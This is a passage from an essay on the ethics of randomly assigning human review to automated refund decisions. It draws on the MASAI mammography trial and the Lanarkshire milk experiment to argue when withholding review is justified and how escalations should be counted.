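In the refund trial, however, nobody loses a review they would otherwise have had, because the retailer currently reviews none of these claims and the trial adds a review for half of them. The retailer also doesn't know whether review is worth having, since reviewers change about 18 correct decisions in every 1,000 to wrong ones and may do worse on other claims when they are busy. If the retailer has enough staff for only 1,000 more reviews, a lottery is a fair way to share them out. When an auditor finds that the system refused a valid claim, the retailer can record the result and then pay the customer.

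The objection is stronger when a trial takes away a protection that people already have, as it would if the retailer tested a *higher* cutoff to save money. MASAI did something similar, since most women in the AI-supported group had one radiologist read their scans instead of two. The researchers had evidence from earlier scans that the AI could identify women at low risk. They kept double reading for the highest-risk scans and set a limit at which they could stop the trial. An ethics authority approved the trial and did not require written consent. Invitations explained the study, and women could opt out, which 127 of 80,160 did. A company that wants to withdraw human review from decisions with serious consequences should meet a similar standard, including approval from someone who doesn't gain from the savings.

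The objection is decisive if good evidence already shows that review prevents serious harm and the operator can provide it, because there is then no uncertainty to justify withholding it. It is also decisive if an error could cause injury or irreversible loss, or if the law gives people a right to human review. Who bears the risk matters too, because an engineering team can agree to test an agent on its own internal tools, but not on behalf of patients at a hospital that uses its software.

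Employees who are worried by an unreviewed claim should also be free to escalate it, as long as the retailer records the exception and counts the claim in its original arm. Many exceptions would make the arms more alike, and the retailer would learn less from the trial. Owen and Varian recall the Lanarkshire milk experiment, which tested whether a daily ration of milk improved schoolchildren's health. Some schools gave the milk to the children they thought needed it most, which may have been the best use of it but badly damaged the evidence on whether milk helped. Owen and Varian suggest that a tie-breaker design might have been a good compromise, with milk for the neediest children and a lottery for those the schools were less sure about.
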